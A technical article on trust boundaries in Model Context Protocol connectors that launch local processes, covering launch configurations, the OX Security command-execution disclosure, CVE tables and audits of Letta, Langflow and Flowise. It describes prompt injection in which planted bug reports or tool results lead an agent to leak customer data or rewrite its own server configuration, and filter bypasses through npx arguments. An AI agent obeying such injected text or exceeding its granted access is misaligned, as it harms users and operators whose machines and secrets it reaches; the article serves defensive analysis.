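# Trust boundaries in tool-connector protocols that launch local processes and reach credentials

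## What a tool connector gives a language-model agent

A language model takes in and produces text; it cannot open a file or query a database on its own. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop, carrying out the actions requested in the model's output and adding the results to the conversation before calling it again. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that sets the format in which the agent exchanges requests and results with a connector, the software that gives the agent access to a tool or data source such as a bug tracker or database.

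The AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol on 25 November 2024. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), Anthropic said it created the standard because every new data source had needed its own custom implementation. Willison (2024), in a piece with the same title, wrote that day that the first working version let the Claude Desktop app start extra processes on the user's computer and exchange messages with them. According to *Anthropic MCP*, a history on the unofficial site MCPowered, the launch included ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, and the protocol moved to the Linux Foundation in December 2025 as part of a new Agentic AI Foundation.

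Running connectors as local processes is the oldest way of using MCP. It raises questions that a remote web service does not, because a local connector runs on the user's own machine, can read the user's files, and very often holds a password or key.

### The parts of a connection

A coding agent on a developer's laptop might have three connectors. The first links the agent to the code host, where the company keeps its repositories and bug reports. The second links it to the customer database, and the third to an archive of the team's chat. The first two connectors run as programs on the laptop, while the chat company runs the third on its own machines.

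In MCP's terms, the coding agent is the host application, the program that the user runs and that contains the agent loop. For each connector, the host creates a client, which opens and manages that connection. The connector is the server, which here means the program that offers tools and data, wherever it runs. Two of the developer's three servers are ordinary programs on the laptop. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), relays a warning that people who confuse local executables with remote servers misjudge what those programs can do.

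A server can offer tools and resources. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as running a query or opening a bug report. A resource is a piece of data with an address, such as a file or a database schema. Each tool comes with a name, a schema for its arguments and a tool description, which explains what the tool does and how to call it. The server's author writes this description, and the model relies on it when picking a tool.

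### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the developer asks why a nightly export fails for one customer. The messages then run much as in the worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*:

1. Each client has already sent its server a `tools/list` request. The database server's reply contains a tool named `run_query`, with its description and schema. The host merges the lists from all three servers and gives the result to the model together with the conversation.
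2. The model puts out a structured request that names `run_query` and supplies a query. So far this is only text, and nothing has run.
3. The host intercepts the request and finds the client that serves this tool. It may show the request to the developer and wait for approval.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The server logs in to the database with its own password and runs the query.
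6. The server returns the rows as text. The host adds them to the conversation and calls the model again.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves approval of tool calls to the host. Its page about tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the host show the arguments before sending them. The page uses "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation, rather than "MUST", which marks a requirement, so a host that sends every call without asking can still conform.

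A server may also reply to a call with a question. In Model Context Protocol's post on the 2026 release candidate, the maintainers give the example of a prompt asking whether to delete three files. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again. Such a prompt helps prevent mistakes by the user or the model, but it does not protect against a malicious server, whose author can leave it out.

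Model Context Protocol's architecture page lists as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and the host is responsible for keeping them apart. The database connector receives a query but not the chat that led to it. Within the conversation, however, bug reports, customer records and chat messages all end up in the same text, and the model can copy from any of them into the arguments of its next call.

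### Stdio beside Streamable HTTP

MCP has two standard transports, which use the same message format. In the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. In the Streamable HTTP transport, the client sends web requests to a server that is already running.

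| | Stdio transport | Streamable HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the server | The client | The server's operator, beforehand |
| Usual location | The user's machine | The operator's machines |
| Channel | Standard input and output, one message per line | Web requests to a single address |
| Clients per server | Typically one | Typically many |
| Account the server runs under | Normally the user's | The operator's |
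| Usual route for a secret | The launch configuration | A token or key sent with each request |
| On the developer's laptop | Code host, customer database | Chat archive |

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers note on its stdio page that the transport's line-by-line messages would work unchanged over a Unix domain socket or a TCP connection, and that only launch, logging, shutdown and restart depend on the server being a child process. An administrator could therefore start the database connector under a separate account and let the agent connect to it, if the host supports that. The maintainers also recommend that a client restart any server that exits unexpectedly, so killing a suspicious connector by hand may just cause the client to start it again.

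### A launch configuration, field by field

To start a local server, the client reads a launch configuration: a stored command with its arguments, working directory and environment variables. For the database connector an entry might look like this, with an invented package name and the password left out:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "customer-db": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/customer-db-connector", "--schema", "sales"],
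      "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

The label `customer-db` is only a display name. `command` is the program the client starts, in this case `npx`, a package runner that downloads a published package and runs it in one step. The client passes the strings in `args` to that program in order. `-y` confirms the installation without asking, the package name determines whose code will run, and the connector interprets any strings after that. `env` lists environment variables for the new process. Some clients also accept a working directory, the folder in which the process starts. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can give the same information on the command line. According to Anthropic's documentation, everything after a double dash is the command to run.

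An argument such as `--schema sales` limits a connector only if the connector's own code enforces it. For example, in the Model Context Protocol's guide to local servers, the sample entry for a file-system server lists the desktop and downloads folders as the directories the server may access. The maintainers warn there that the server runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. An honest server without bugs will keep to the two folders, but the operating system does not enforce that limit.

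That warning follows from how operating systems control access, which depends mainly on the account a process runs under. A child process normally runs under the same account as its parent, so the database connector can open the developer's source code, SSH keys and documents, although it needs none of them. It can usually also open the launch configuration and read the secret meant for the code-host connector. The separation between servers that MCP assigns to the host covers protocol messages, but does not stop two programs under one account from reading each other's files.

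The `env` block sets environment variables, which are named strings that a parent process passes to a child process at the start. Developers often use them to pass secrets, and the guide's entry for a web-search server has an API key in its `env` block. All code inside the connector's process can read these variables, including every library the connector's author used, and any program the connector starts will normally receive them too.

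It is less certain how much of its own environment a client also passes to the server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study mainly of servers on the public internet, states that local servers inherit the process environment. But the guide's troubleshooting advice is to add a standard Windows variable to the entry by hand if a server cannot find it, which suggests that Claude Desktop passes on only part of its environment. If a client passes on everything, the database connector would also receive any cloud key that the developer had set for other work before starting the agent.

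### Three grants that come with one connector

A developer who adds the database connector grants three rights. The first is the right to call a tool, which lets the model's output trigger one function with chosen arguments. The host grants this right for each call or through a standing approval. The second is the right to start a program, which comes from the launch configuration and takes effect when the host application starts, before anyone has asked a question. Even if the model never calls the connector's tools, the connector runs with its full reach, meaning everything it can read, change or contact with the rights and secrets it holds. The third is the right to use those secrets, and whoever issued them determines what they allow. A connector might offer a single tool for looking up customers but hold a password that allows it to delete tables.

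Revoking one of these permissions does not revoke the others. Denying every tool call leaves the process running. Deleting the entry prevents the next launch, but a program that has already copied the password elsewhere can use it until somebody changes it. Changing the password doesn't stop a program on the laptop from reading the developer's files. The chat archive is simpler because its remote server has no permission to start anything on the laptop. The developer grants it only tool calls and the use of a credential.

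Documentation tends not to separate the model's requests from the program that serves them. The guide for Claude Desktop says that approving each action gives the user "full control over what Claude can access and modify", and also warns about account permissions. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the model's requests and the warning is about the program. Gaire and colleagues report that human approval is the primary and often the only defence against the risks of agents. If so, that defence covers the tool calls but not the process or its secrets.

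### Trust boundaries and prompt injection

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different authority, and so must be checked. On the laptop, one boundary lies between whoever can edit the launch configuration and the client that acts on it, because an edit there becomes a running program. The model's requests cross another on their way to the tools, and the database connector's queries cross one at the database, which has its own accounts and permissions. Tool results also cross a boundary on their way back, which is easy to overlook because a result looks like mere data.

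The danger in tool results is prompt injection, in which the model treats text it reads as instructions, although the user did not give them. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and tool outputs among the places such text can appear. If the code host accepts bug reports from the public, a stranger can write text that the coding agent will later read. If a report contains an order, the model may follow it, for instance by looking up a customer and posting the record in a public comment. This can happen even when every program involved works as its author intended. Padilla traces several kinds of MCP vulnerability to the way an agent reads tool descriptions and resources as trusted context and then generates the arguments for a tool call.

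Prompt injection works through the tools the model can call. It does not start new programs on the laptop by itself, but it can lead to that if one of the tools runs commands or writes to the launch configuration file.

### What the 2026-07-28 revision changed

The current revision of MCP is named for its release date, 28 July 2026. In the release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers report that the main software libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month and that the protocol no longer keeps a session. Under the previous revision, a client opened with a handshake, and a remote server could issue a session identifier that the client then had to repeat. Now every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a client can send a `server/discover` request to learn beforehand what a server supports. The change mainly benefits operators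 of remote servers, who can let any copy of a server answer any request. The revision also tightens the authorization rules.

Some of the changes affect the threat model. Servers may no longer initiate requests, and must include any question for the user in the reply to a call. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as an open transaction, now returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The transport used to carry that identifier where the model could not see it, but it now appears in the conversation beside text from every other connector. The tools page therefore advises servers to check the caller's authorization each time the identifier is used. A server without authentication cannot do this, so anyone who has the identifier can use it, and it should be hard to guess and expire soon.

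The maintainers have deprecated Roots, which let a client tell a server which folders to work in, and Sampling, which let a server request text from the host's own model. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide on the foundation's blog, that Sampling had complicated trust boundaries. Both features will keep working for at least twelve months, so a threat model written now still has to include them.

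Old behaviour will also persist because the official TypeScript library, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, supports the new revision but still performs the 2025 handshake by default. A developer can switch on automatic negotiation. Over stdio, the library then tests the new version on a disposable second process, so one connection may run the configured command twice.

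For stdio, the revision removed the handshake and limited the server's output to responses and notifications. The full changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, lists no change to how a client starts a local server. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) keeps the rule that the client launches the server as a subprocess, with the same wording as the previous revision's transport page, Model Context Protocol (2025). The 2026 page has rules for messages, shutdown and restart, but none on where the command may come from, who must approve it or which account the process should run under. Security researchers and the maintainers disagree about whether that is a flaw in the protocol.

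## Locating the trust boundary when a client launches a local server

Developers who write an MCP client can take the launch code from a software kit, a library that implements the protocol in one programming language. The MCP project maintains official kits for several languages. In the Python and TypeScript kits, only a few lines of code start a process from a launch configuration.

### From configuration to process

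In both kits, the client copies the launch configuration into an object named `StdioServerParameters`. According to the Python source in Model Context Protocol's reference documentation, the object holds the configuration's four fields and two settings for text encoding. The TypeScript reference, Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, lists the same four fields plus settings for error output and message size. The command can be any string, and no field records who supplied it or whether anyone approved it.

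In simplified form, the kit then does this:

```
environment = default variables + env from the configuration
process     = start(command, args, environment, working directory)
connection  = send the first message and wait for a valid reply
```

For the database connector, the second line has the operating system start `npx`. The client sends its first message only after that, either the old handshake or a request under the current revision. If the program does not reply as an MCP server would, the client reports a failed connection.

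A command that has nothing to do with MCP therefore still runs. A program that deletes a folder or copies a key needs no message from the client and may finish before the client sends one. The application-security company OX Security objects to this behavior. Its technical post, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, points out that the caller gets an error only after the command has run.

A kit probably could not reverse that order, because a file name does not reveal whether a program implements MCP. Unless somebody has vouched for the program beforehand, the client has to start it to find out. The Python documentation lists two launch errors, one for when the operating system cannot start the process and one for when the parameters contain a null byte, a character that operating systems do not allow in a command. Neither error depends on whether the program is a server. When the connection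 ends, the kit closes the program's input, waits and then kills the process and its children, but by then the program has already deleted the folder. A successful connection does not show that the program is safe either, because a malicious program can also be a working server.

Frameworks built on the kits may add no checks of their own. The security company Cantina quotes the launch code from LangChain's adapter, which connects that agent framework to MCP. The quoted code checks that a command and arguments are present, then opens the session.

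### Starting a program without a shell

Some accounts describe the problem as if the kits ran text in a shell. Hackaday, for instance, wrote that the commands run "in a server-side shell". A shell interprets typed command lines, including the characters that chain commands together. Shell injection occurs when software inserts someone's text into a command line and the text contains those characters.

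The TypeScript kit passes the program's name and its arguments to the operating system as separate items instead of building such a line, so a semicolon inside an argument has no special meaning. In the code that Cantina quotes, the launch call sets its shell option to false. A copy of one of the kit's tests, *cross-spawn.test.ts*, on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, checks for the same setting. The separation is less clear-cut on Windows, where `npx` is a batch script that the system's command interpreter has to run.

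None of this offers much protection, since anyone who can choose the command can name a shell as the program to start. Stripping special characters helps against shell injection, but not against a caller who can choose the program and its arguments. Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, stripped special characters, and OX Security still got a command through.

### Which environment variables the server inherits

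Each kit copies only a short list of named variables from the client's environment, then adds the entries from the configuration's `env` block, which take precedence when names collide. On macOS and Linux, the TypeScript list is `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`, according to an older copy of the file in Glama's *Codebase MCP*. The list is based on the defaults of `sudo`, a command that runs a program under another account, according to a comment in that copy. The Windows list there has eleven names, mostly for the search path, the user's profile and system folders. Both kits also skip any variable whose value begins with `()`, which marks an exported shell function.

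With these defaults, the database connector does not receive a cloud key that the developer set before starting the agent. LangChain documents the same behaviour for its adapter. Padilla's statement that local servers inherit the process environment is therefore too broad for clients that use the kits this way. A client can still copy its full environment into `env` or use its own launch code, so a threat model should record what each client passes.

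The short list prevents accidental leaks but does little against a hostile server, which can still open the file where a cloud tool stores the user's key. On Linux, the server can usually also read the starting environment of other processes under the same account, including the client's.

The `env` block deserves the same suspicion as the command. `PATH` lists the folders the operating system searches for a program, so someone who controls only that variable may be able to make the name `npx` refer to a different file. Cantina counts the command, arguments, environment, and working directory as parts of the launch that an attacker can use.

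### The boundary lies before the launch

The Model Context Protocol maintainers say in a summary of their security policy that their kit does not protect a client from a server it has started over stdio, or the server from the client. A malicious server can already execute code because somebody ran it, and a malicious client already controls the process it started. The maintainers reject vulnerability reports in which one side can only crash, hang or exhaust the other, unless the same code is reachable over a remote transport or the bug lets a program escape a sandbox. They write that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing the isolation.

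This policy covers the two processes but not the text that a server returns to the model. If neither process is safe from the other once both are running, any check on whether a program should run has to happen before the operating system starts it. The trust boundary for the launch is then between whoever supplies the configuration and the client.

Whether a launch crosses that boundary depends on whether the person who supplied the command could already run programs on the machine. A developer who types in the entry for the database connector gains nothing, because they could have run the same command in a terminal. A visitor to a hosted application who can fill in the command field gains the ability to run programs on the operator's machine. If the model can edit the configuration file, anyone whose text the model reads may gain that ability on the developer's laptop.

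Cantina lists three conditions for an attack of this kind: a place that accepts launch settings, a way for untrusted input to reach it, and a client that runs the result with meaningful rights. An auditor can start from the calls that create `StdioServerParameters`, or `StdioClientTransport` in TypeScript, and trace each field back to its source.

Cantina cites the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026, which contain the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution". It also cites SEP-1024, a proposal that made consent a requirement for clients that install local servers. Under the project's security guidance, a client that offers one-click installation must show the exact command, mark the operation as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. The standard therefore has a consent rule, but the rule is not on the page that defines the stdio transport.

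### The OX Security disclosure

OX Security published its findings on 15 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. OX Security's announcement, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, describes a critical, systemic vulnerability in the official kits for every supported language. The company's researchers argue that developers who build on the kits unknowingly inherit the vulnerability.

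ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the research began with GPT Researcher, an automated research tool that let users enter the command for a custom server. The researchers found that any command ran on the machine, even when no server started. They first suspected LangChain's adapter, which the tool uses, then traced the behaviour to the official kit beneath it.

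OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the resulting cases into four families:

- **Open configuration.** An application accepts a command from a user, with or without a login, and passes it to the kit.
- **Bypassed filters.** The application permits only certain programs, but one of those programs can run something else if it receives suitable arguments.
- **Prompt injection.** Text from an attacker leads a coding assistant to change its own MCP configuration.
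- **Hidden stdio support.** The application's web page offers only remote connections, but the code behind it still accepts a request for a local launch.

The announcement has a different fourth family, malicious entries in public directories of MCP servers. The Hacker News (2026) merged this family with altered requests, but the two involve different boundaries. An altered request abuses an application's input handling, while a malicious directory entry abuses the user's trust in a publisher.

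OX's material is also inconsistent about the third family. The announcement lists two AI code editors, Windsurf and Cursor, under "zero-click" prompt injection, but its question-and-answer section says that only Windsurf required no user action. The advisory matches the question-and-answer section. In the other assistants OX tested, the user had to approve at least one step.

A CVE number identifies one publicly catalogued vulnerability. The table combines the announcement's list with the later additions in the advisory.

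| Product | CVE number | How the command got in | Status in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Configuration screen, or a hostile web page the user opens | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Server settings, after login | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Server settings | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Web interface, without login | Reported |
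| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Server settings, after open registration | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Public management interface | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 (advisory) | Network request | Reported |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Server settings, after login | Not listed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Arguments of a permitted program | Warning |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Arguments of a permitted program | Not listed |
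| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Model edits the configuration | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Request altered to select stdio | Patched |

The announcement gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz, so its ten rows contain only nine different numbers. The Hacker News repeated the duplicate. The advisory assigns CVE-2026-30616 to Jaaz, which suggests a copying error in the announcement. Anyone matching these numbers against installed software should confirm them in the CVE registry. The status column also needs checking, because the announcement marks DocsGPT as patched, while the advisory credits the fix to the product's official website and still lists version 0.15.0, the latest version at the time, as affected.

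The advisory also lists five earlier CVEs that other researchers had reported separately in 2025 and 2026, including one for Cursor and one for MCP Inspector, the project's own debugging tool. OX attributes all five to the same core issue.

### What the figures count

OX's headline figures are more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Neither the announcement nor the advisory explains how the company arrived at them. An OX landing page with the same title as the technical post attributes the 150 million downloads to the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust kits.

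Library download counts are a poor measure of exposure because they include repeated downloads by automated builds and downloads for applications that only ever launch one fixed command.

The server counts have a different weakness, which is that they may cover the wrong programs. The advisory's cases concern applications that act as clients and accept a launch configuration from outside, but a scan for public MCP servers would mainly find programs at the other end of the connection, many of which may never launch anything. OX also calls hosted applications "servers" and does not state which kind it counted.

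Retellings have made the numbers even less precise. bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, reports the upper estimate as more than 200,000 public servers. OX Security's own cheat sheet is titled *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, but its text has "50M+ downloads" and describes all 200,000 servers as exposed. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* points out that 7,000 is the figure for public exposure, and that the larger figure does not establish that 200,000 internet-facing servers are exploitable.

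OX gives a source for one smaller number. It used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 915 publicly accessible installations of Langflow, another workflow builder. OX does not claim to have tested each one.

The demonstrations are better evidence than the totals. OX reports that it ran commands on six live platforms, and for several products the advisory names the source files the input passes through. Several vendors then changed their software. This supports the claim that applications using the kits repeatedly make the same mistake. Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server after the disclosure, similarly reads the advisory as documenting untrusted launch parameters in clients, which is a narrower finding than the headline suggests.

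### Two replies from Anthropic

OX asked Anthropic to change the kits, and Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". According to OX, Anthropic also regards the launch model as a secure default and considers sanitizing input the developer's job. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes this fuller account to OX and notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record.

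ITPro, however, quotes a longer statement to OX in which Anthropic says the report is not a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". ITPro places this right after the "expected behaviour" reply, as though both answered the same complaint. But launching a process through the kit involves no file change or permission prompt. The statement makes sense as a reply about coding assistants such as Claude Code, in which the model proposes an edit to a configuration file and the user accepts or refuses it.

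The two replies should be assessed separately. The reply about the kit is that a function for starting programs starts whichever program the caller names, and that the caller must decide whose input to accept. The reply about file changes depends on users understanding what they approve. OX disputes this, writing that users can allow an edit without knowing its contents or purpose. The reply also doesn't apply to Windsurf, where OX found that the change took effect without any approval.

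According to bdtechtalks, LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. LangChain holds application authors responsible for validating input, and makers of code editors argue that users must decide which workspaces to trust. OX's advisory lists other projects that declined to make changes, including FastMCP, NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit and Google's Gemini CLI. Some vendors replied that they already run the commands in a sandbox. OX accepts that this protects other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or as a proxy.

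SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic updated its guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution". That advice is weak unless it also specifies which input developers should distrust.

### Would the proposed fixes have worked?

A remote party cannot trigger a local launch with an MCP message alone. The launch command comes from the client's configuration, and some application has to let outside input into that configuration, so calling this a flaw in the protocol is imprecise. A commenter on Hackaday's article compared it to configuring the Apache web server to run a destructive command, which would not be the fault of the web's protocol. Another replied that Apache is not configured that way by default and usually runs with limited permissions.

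OX's case is stronger as a criticism of the kits' design. At least a dozen products made closely related mistakes, and developers cannot tell from the name `StdioServerParameters` that the object can run anything. OX told ITPro that tens of thousands of implementers cannot each be expected to discover the danger.

OX has proposed three remedies. Its technical post suggests that developers define the permitted commands in advance and accept user input only as a choice among them. The announcement suggests that Anthropic build either this or a command allowlist into the kits. A summary on daily.dev describes the allowlist as a default that would block high-risk programs such as `bash`. The third remedy is a flag, `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, that a developer would have to set before the kit accepted arbitrary commands. OX has not published a trial of any of these remedies, but its own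 cases allow a rough test.

| Reported case | Preset commands | Allowlist of program names | "Unsafe" flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open configuration (LiteLLM, Langflow and others) | Yes, but users can no longer add servers freely | Only the simplest attacks | Only if the warning had changed the design |
| Bypassed filters (Flowise, Upsonic) | Yes, if the arguments are fixed too | No | Unlikely |
| Hidden stdio support (DocsGPT, Letta) | Yes | Only the simplest attacks | Possibly |
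| Edited configuration (Windsurf) | Only if the model cannot edit the presets | No, if the attacker uses a permitted program | No |
| Malicious directory entry | Only if someone rejects the entry | No, if it uses a package runner | No |

Preset commands work best because an attacker cannot supply the command. The operator stores complete commands, including arguments, and a request contains only an identifier such as `customer-db`. This suits a hosted application whose operator knows which connectors its customers need. On a developer's laptop, the configuration file is already a list of preset commands, so security depends mostly on who can write to that file.

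An allowlist of program names does much worse. Flowise and Upsonic each had one, and OX's researchers bypassed both with an option that makes `npx` run another command. They concluded that ad hoc filtering is not enough. A kit-wide list would have to include `npx`, `python` and similar programs because ordinary connectors need them. These programs run whatever code they receive, so blocking `bash` would not stop an attacker from using them. Even if the `npx` option were also blocked, an attacker could publish a package and have `npx` run it.

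Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that the kits could block arbitrary commands by default and make developers opt in through a clearly named setting. The setting would act on developers rather than attackers, since a reviewer could search for it and a developer might reconsider exposing the feature to strangers. DocsGPT and Letta would most plausibly have benefited, because their web pages did not offer stdio and a default refusal might have exposed the leftover code path. The default would not have helped if the same code also served local installations and its developers had enabled the setting for those.

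Developers might also set the flag by habit. OX's own example sets it for an ordinary launch of a Python program. A kit cannot distinguish a legitimate connector from any other program, so a general-purpose client such as a code editor would need the flag for every server its users add. Windsurf would have had it switched on. The flag would be more informative if the kits first had a preset mode for ordinary use, because setting the flag would then mark an exception.

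The consent rule in SEP-1024 helps on a laptop, where a prompt showing the full command gives the owner a chance to refuse it. In a hosted application, the person who sees the prompt may be the attacker, who will approve it, so the operator needs to approve the command before any customer connects.

SecurityWeek lists another proposal, sandboxing commands at the protocol level. This would have reduced the damage in all five groups of cases without preventing the launch. The operating system and the client would have to do most of the work, since a message format cannot restrict a process. Model Context Protocol's page for its security group lists stdio process isolation as a topic shared with the working group on transports.

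The Python kit's source as of September 2026 has neither an allowlist nor an unsafe flag. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision moves security enforcement from the protocol towards endpoints and developers, the opposite of what OX had asked for. An application that accepts launch settings from anyone other than the machine's owner must therefore check those settings in its own code.

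## Tracing which inputs can reach the launch command in a hosted service

Suppose the developer's company moves its agent from the laptops to one shared server, with a web page where staff can add connectors by entering a command, arguments, a working directory and environment variables. The program then starts on the server under the agent service's account. The same launch gave a laptop user no new power, but it now lets someone who was only allowed to open a web page run programs on the company's server. This is remote code execution, and it requires no bug in the launch code.

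The attacker gains whatever the service's account can reach. IBM's 2026 bulletin *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* covers a flaw in its workflow builder Langflow that let users read files on the server (CVE-2026-7646). These included other users' documents, the database, the process's environment variables and the secret Langflow uses to sign login tokens. A program launched under the same account could normally read all of this too. With the signing secret, an attacker could probably also forge tokens in other users' names.

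According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), the cloud-security company Sysdig watched one operator use two other Langflow flaws in June to collect model-provider keys, cloud credentials and database secrets. Neither flaw involved a launch configuration, but a launched program would find the same kinds of secrets. Sysdig also noted that code execution alone does not reach other customers when the platform gives each customer a separate sandboxed worker. A threat model should therefore record where the process starts as well as who can start it.

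### Following the launch fields to their sources

It is easier to audit backwards from the launch, because an application usually has few launch calls and many ways in.

1. Find every launch call. Besides the kits' `StdioServerParameters` and `StdioClientTransport`, Cantina's *how Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution* lists two search terms: LangChain's `MultiServerMCPClient` and the setting `transport: "stdio"`. Products often wrap these calls in functions of their own, so the auditor should search for the callers of each wrapper too.
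2. Follow the command, arguments, working directory and environment back separately. If a value comes from a database or a stored file, find all the code that can write to it.
3. Mark who controls each source. It may be the operator, an account holder, an anonymous visitor, the author of an imported file, or the model. Cantina advises treating request parameters, model output, configuration files and stored tool definitions as untrusted until proven otherwise.

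For the company's connector page, the result might look like this:

| Field | Source | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Connector record in the database | Any account holder, through the settings page or an import |
| Arguments | The same record, plus a schema name from each request | Any account holder |
| Working directory | A constant in the code | The company's developers |
| Environment | The same record, plus a password from the secret store | Any account holder; administrators for the password |

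The company has sole control over only the working directory. If it also fixed the command's value, others could still influence two fields, either of which could change what runs.

The auditor should also note which checks each path passes through and what event starts the process. IBM's *MCP Server Configuration Validator Bypass via File Upload API* (2026) describes a Langflow flaw from July 2026 that shows why. Langflow checked a configuration when it arrived through the interface meant for MCP settings. But users could also upload a file with the name Langflow used for stored MCP settings, and the upload function did not run the check. When Langflow later listed the user's servers, it read the file and started the processes without checking it. Exploiting the flaw, CVE-2026-7755, required an account, and version 1.10.1 fixed it.

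An auditor who started at the settings page would have found a working check. Tracing back from the launch leads to the stored file and then to both functions that can write it. A check immediately before the launch would have covered both paths.

### Letta's hidden transport

Letta is a platform for building agents that keep a memory between conversations. Its web page let logged-in users connect an MCP server over Streamable HTTP or SSE, an older network transport. OX Security read the source code and found that Letta's server also accepted stdio. The researchers pressed the page's "Test connection" button, intercepted the outgoing request and replaced the network settings with a local command, which Letta's production server ran.

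The boundary failed because Letta enforced the choice of transport only in the user's browser, where the user can change any request before it is sent. The source of each value in a trace is therefore the request rather than the form, and anyone who can send a request controls every field the server accepts, including those the form doesn't show. DocsGPT, a tool for asking questions about documents, had the same flaw.

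Testing a connection to a stdio server fully launches the server, although the test sounds harmless. Any approval that Letta had attached to saving the connector would therefore have come too late to prevent the launch.

### Langflow's sessions for anonymous visitors

Langflow did show stdio in its settings, which is reasonable for a tool designed for local use, as Langflow was. OX Security found that any visitor to a publicly reachable installation could get a session token by opening the page or sending one simple request. The visitor could then run a command by sending another request with the token and a launch configuration. OX traced the configuration from Langflow's MCP utility file into `StdioServerParameters` and from there to the process. OX reported this on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

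The token came from auto-login, a feature that lets a developer working alone skip the password. IBM's description of CVE-2026-9103, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), covers versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. Auto-login was on by default, and while it was on, the login endpoint gave any caller on the network a long-lived token with superuser rights. Allowing only administrators to add connectors would not have helped, because any caller could become an administrator. Intruder advised upgrading to 1.10.1 or switching auto-login off.

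After that upgrade, IBM published another bulletin on 28 October 2026 describing four new flaws in Langflow's own code. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that two of them can be exploited without an account and score 9.8 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. They affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

The first, CVE-2026-93680, is an authentication failure. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that the earlier fixes shortened the life of the tokens, but the endpoint still issued them to anonymous callers. A shorter life limits how long a stolen token can be used, but it does little to stop an attacker who can request a new one whenever the old one expires.

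The second, CVE-2026-110186, lets an attacker run arbitrary code on the server. KIberblick notes that IBM's bulletin describes both flaws only briefly, and relies on The Hacker News for the detail that one of them works through the listing of MCP tools. That must be the code-execution flaw, since the other is the incomplete auto-login fix. An attack through tool listing is plausible because Langflow also started processes while listing servers in the July case, but this does not prove that the attack uses a stdio launch.

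A trace can easily miss code written by Langflow's built-in assistant. Through CVE-2026-110193, another of the October flaws, a user with few privileges could get the assistant to write and submit component code containing operating-system commands. Disabling stdio would not close that path, because the code enters as part of a workflow.

| IBM disclosure, 2026 | What was open | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
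| 2 July | Uploaded MCP settings skipped the check | 1.10.1 |
| 17 July | Auto-login gave anonymous callers long-lived superuser tokens | 1.10.1, incompletely |
| 31 July | Checks on the command, parameters and Docker arguments had gaps | 1.11.0 |
| 28 October | Auto-login still gave anonymous callers a session; code execution without an account | 1.13.0 |

IBM names no workaround for the October flaws, so operators need version 1.13.0. According to KIberblick, those who have been working without a password must first switch the account to password login. The site also advises replacing all stored keys if the installation was open to the internet. It reported no known attacks as of 3 November, although a public module for the testing toolkit Metasploit already used the authentication flaw to list MCP tools.

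The lack of reported attacks is weak reassurance. *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit an earlier Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure in March, before anyone had published exploit code.

### Flowise's permitted commands

Flowise's developers had recognized the danger of stdio and added the allowlist and character filter that OX Security bypassed with an `npx` option. The allowlist checked the program's name as intended, but it did not cover what a permitted program would do with its arguments.

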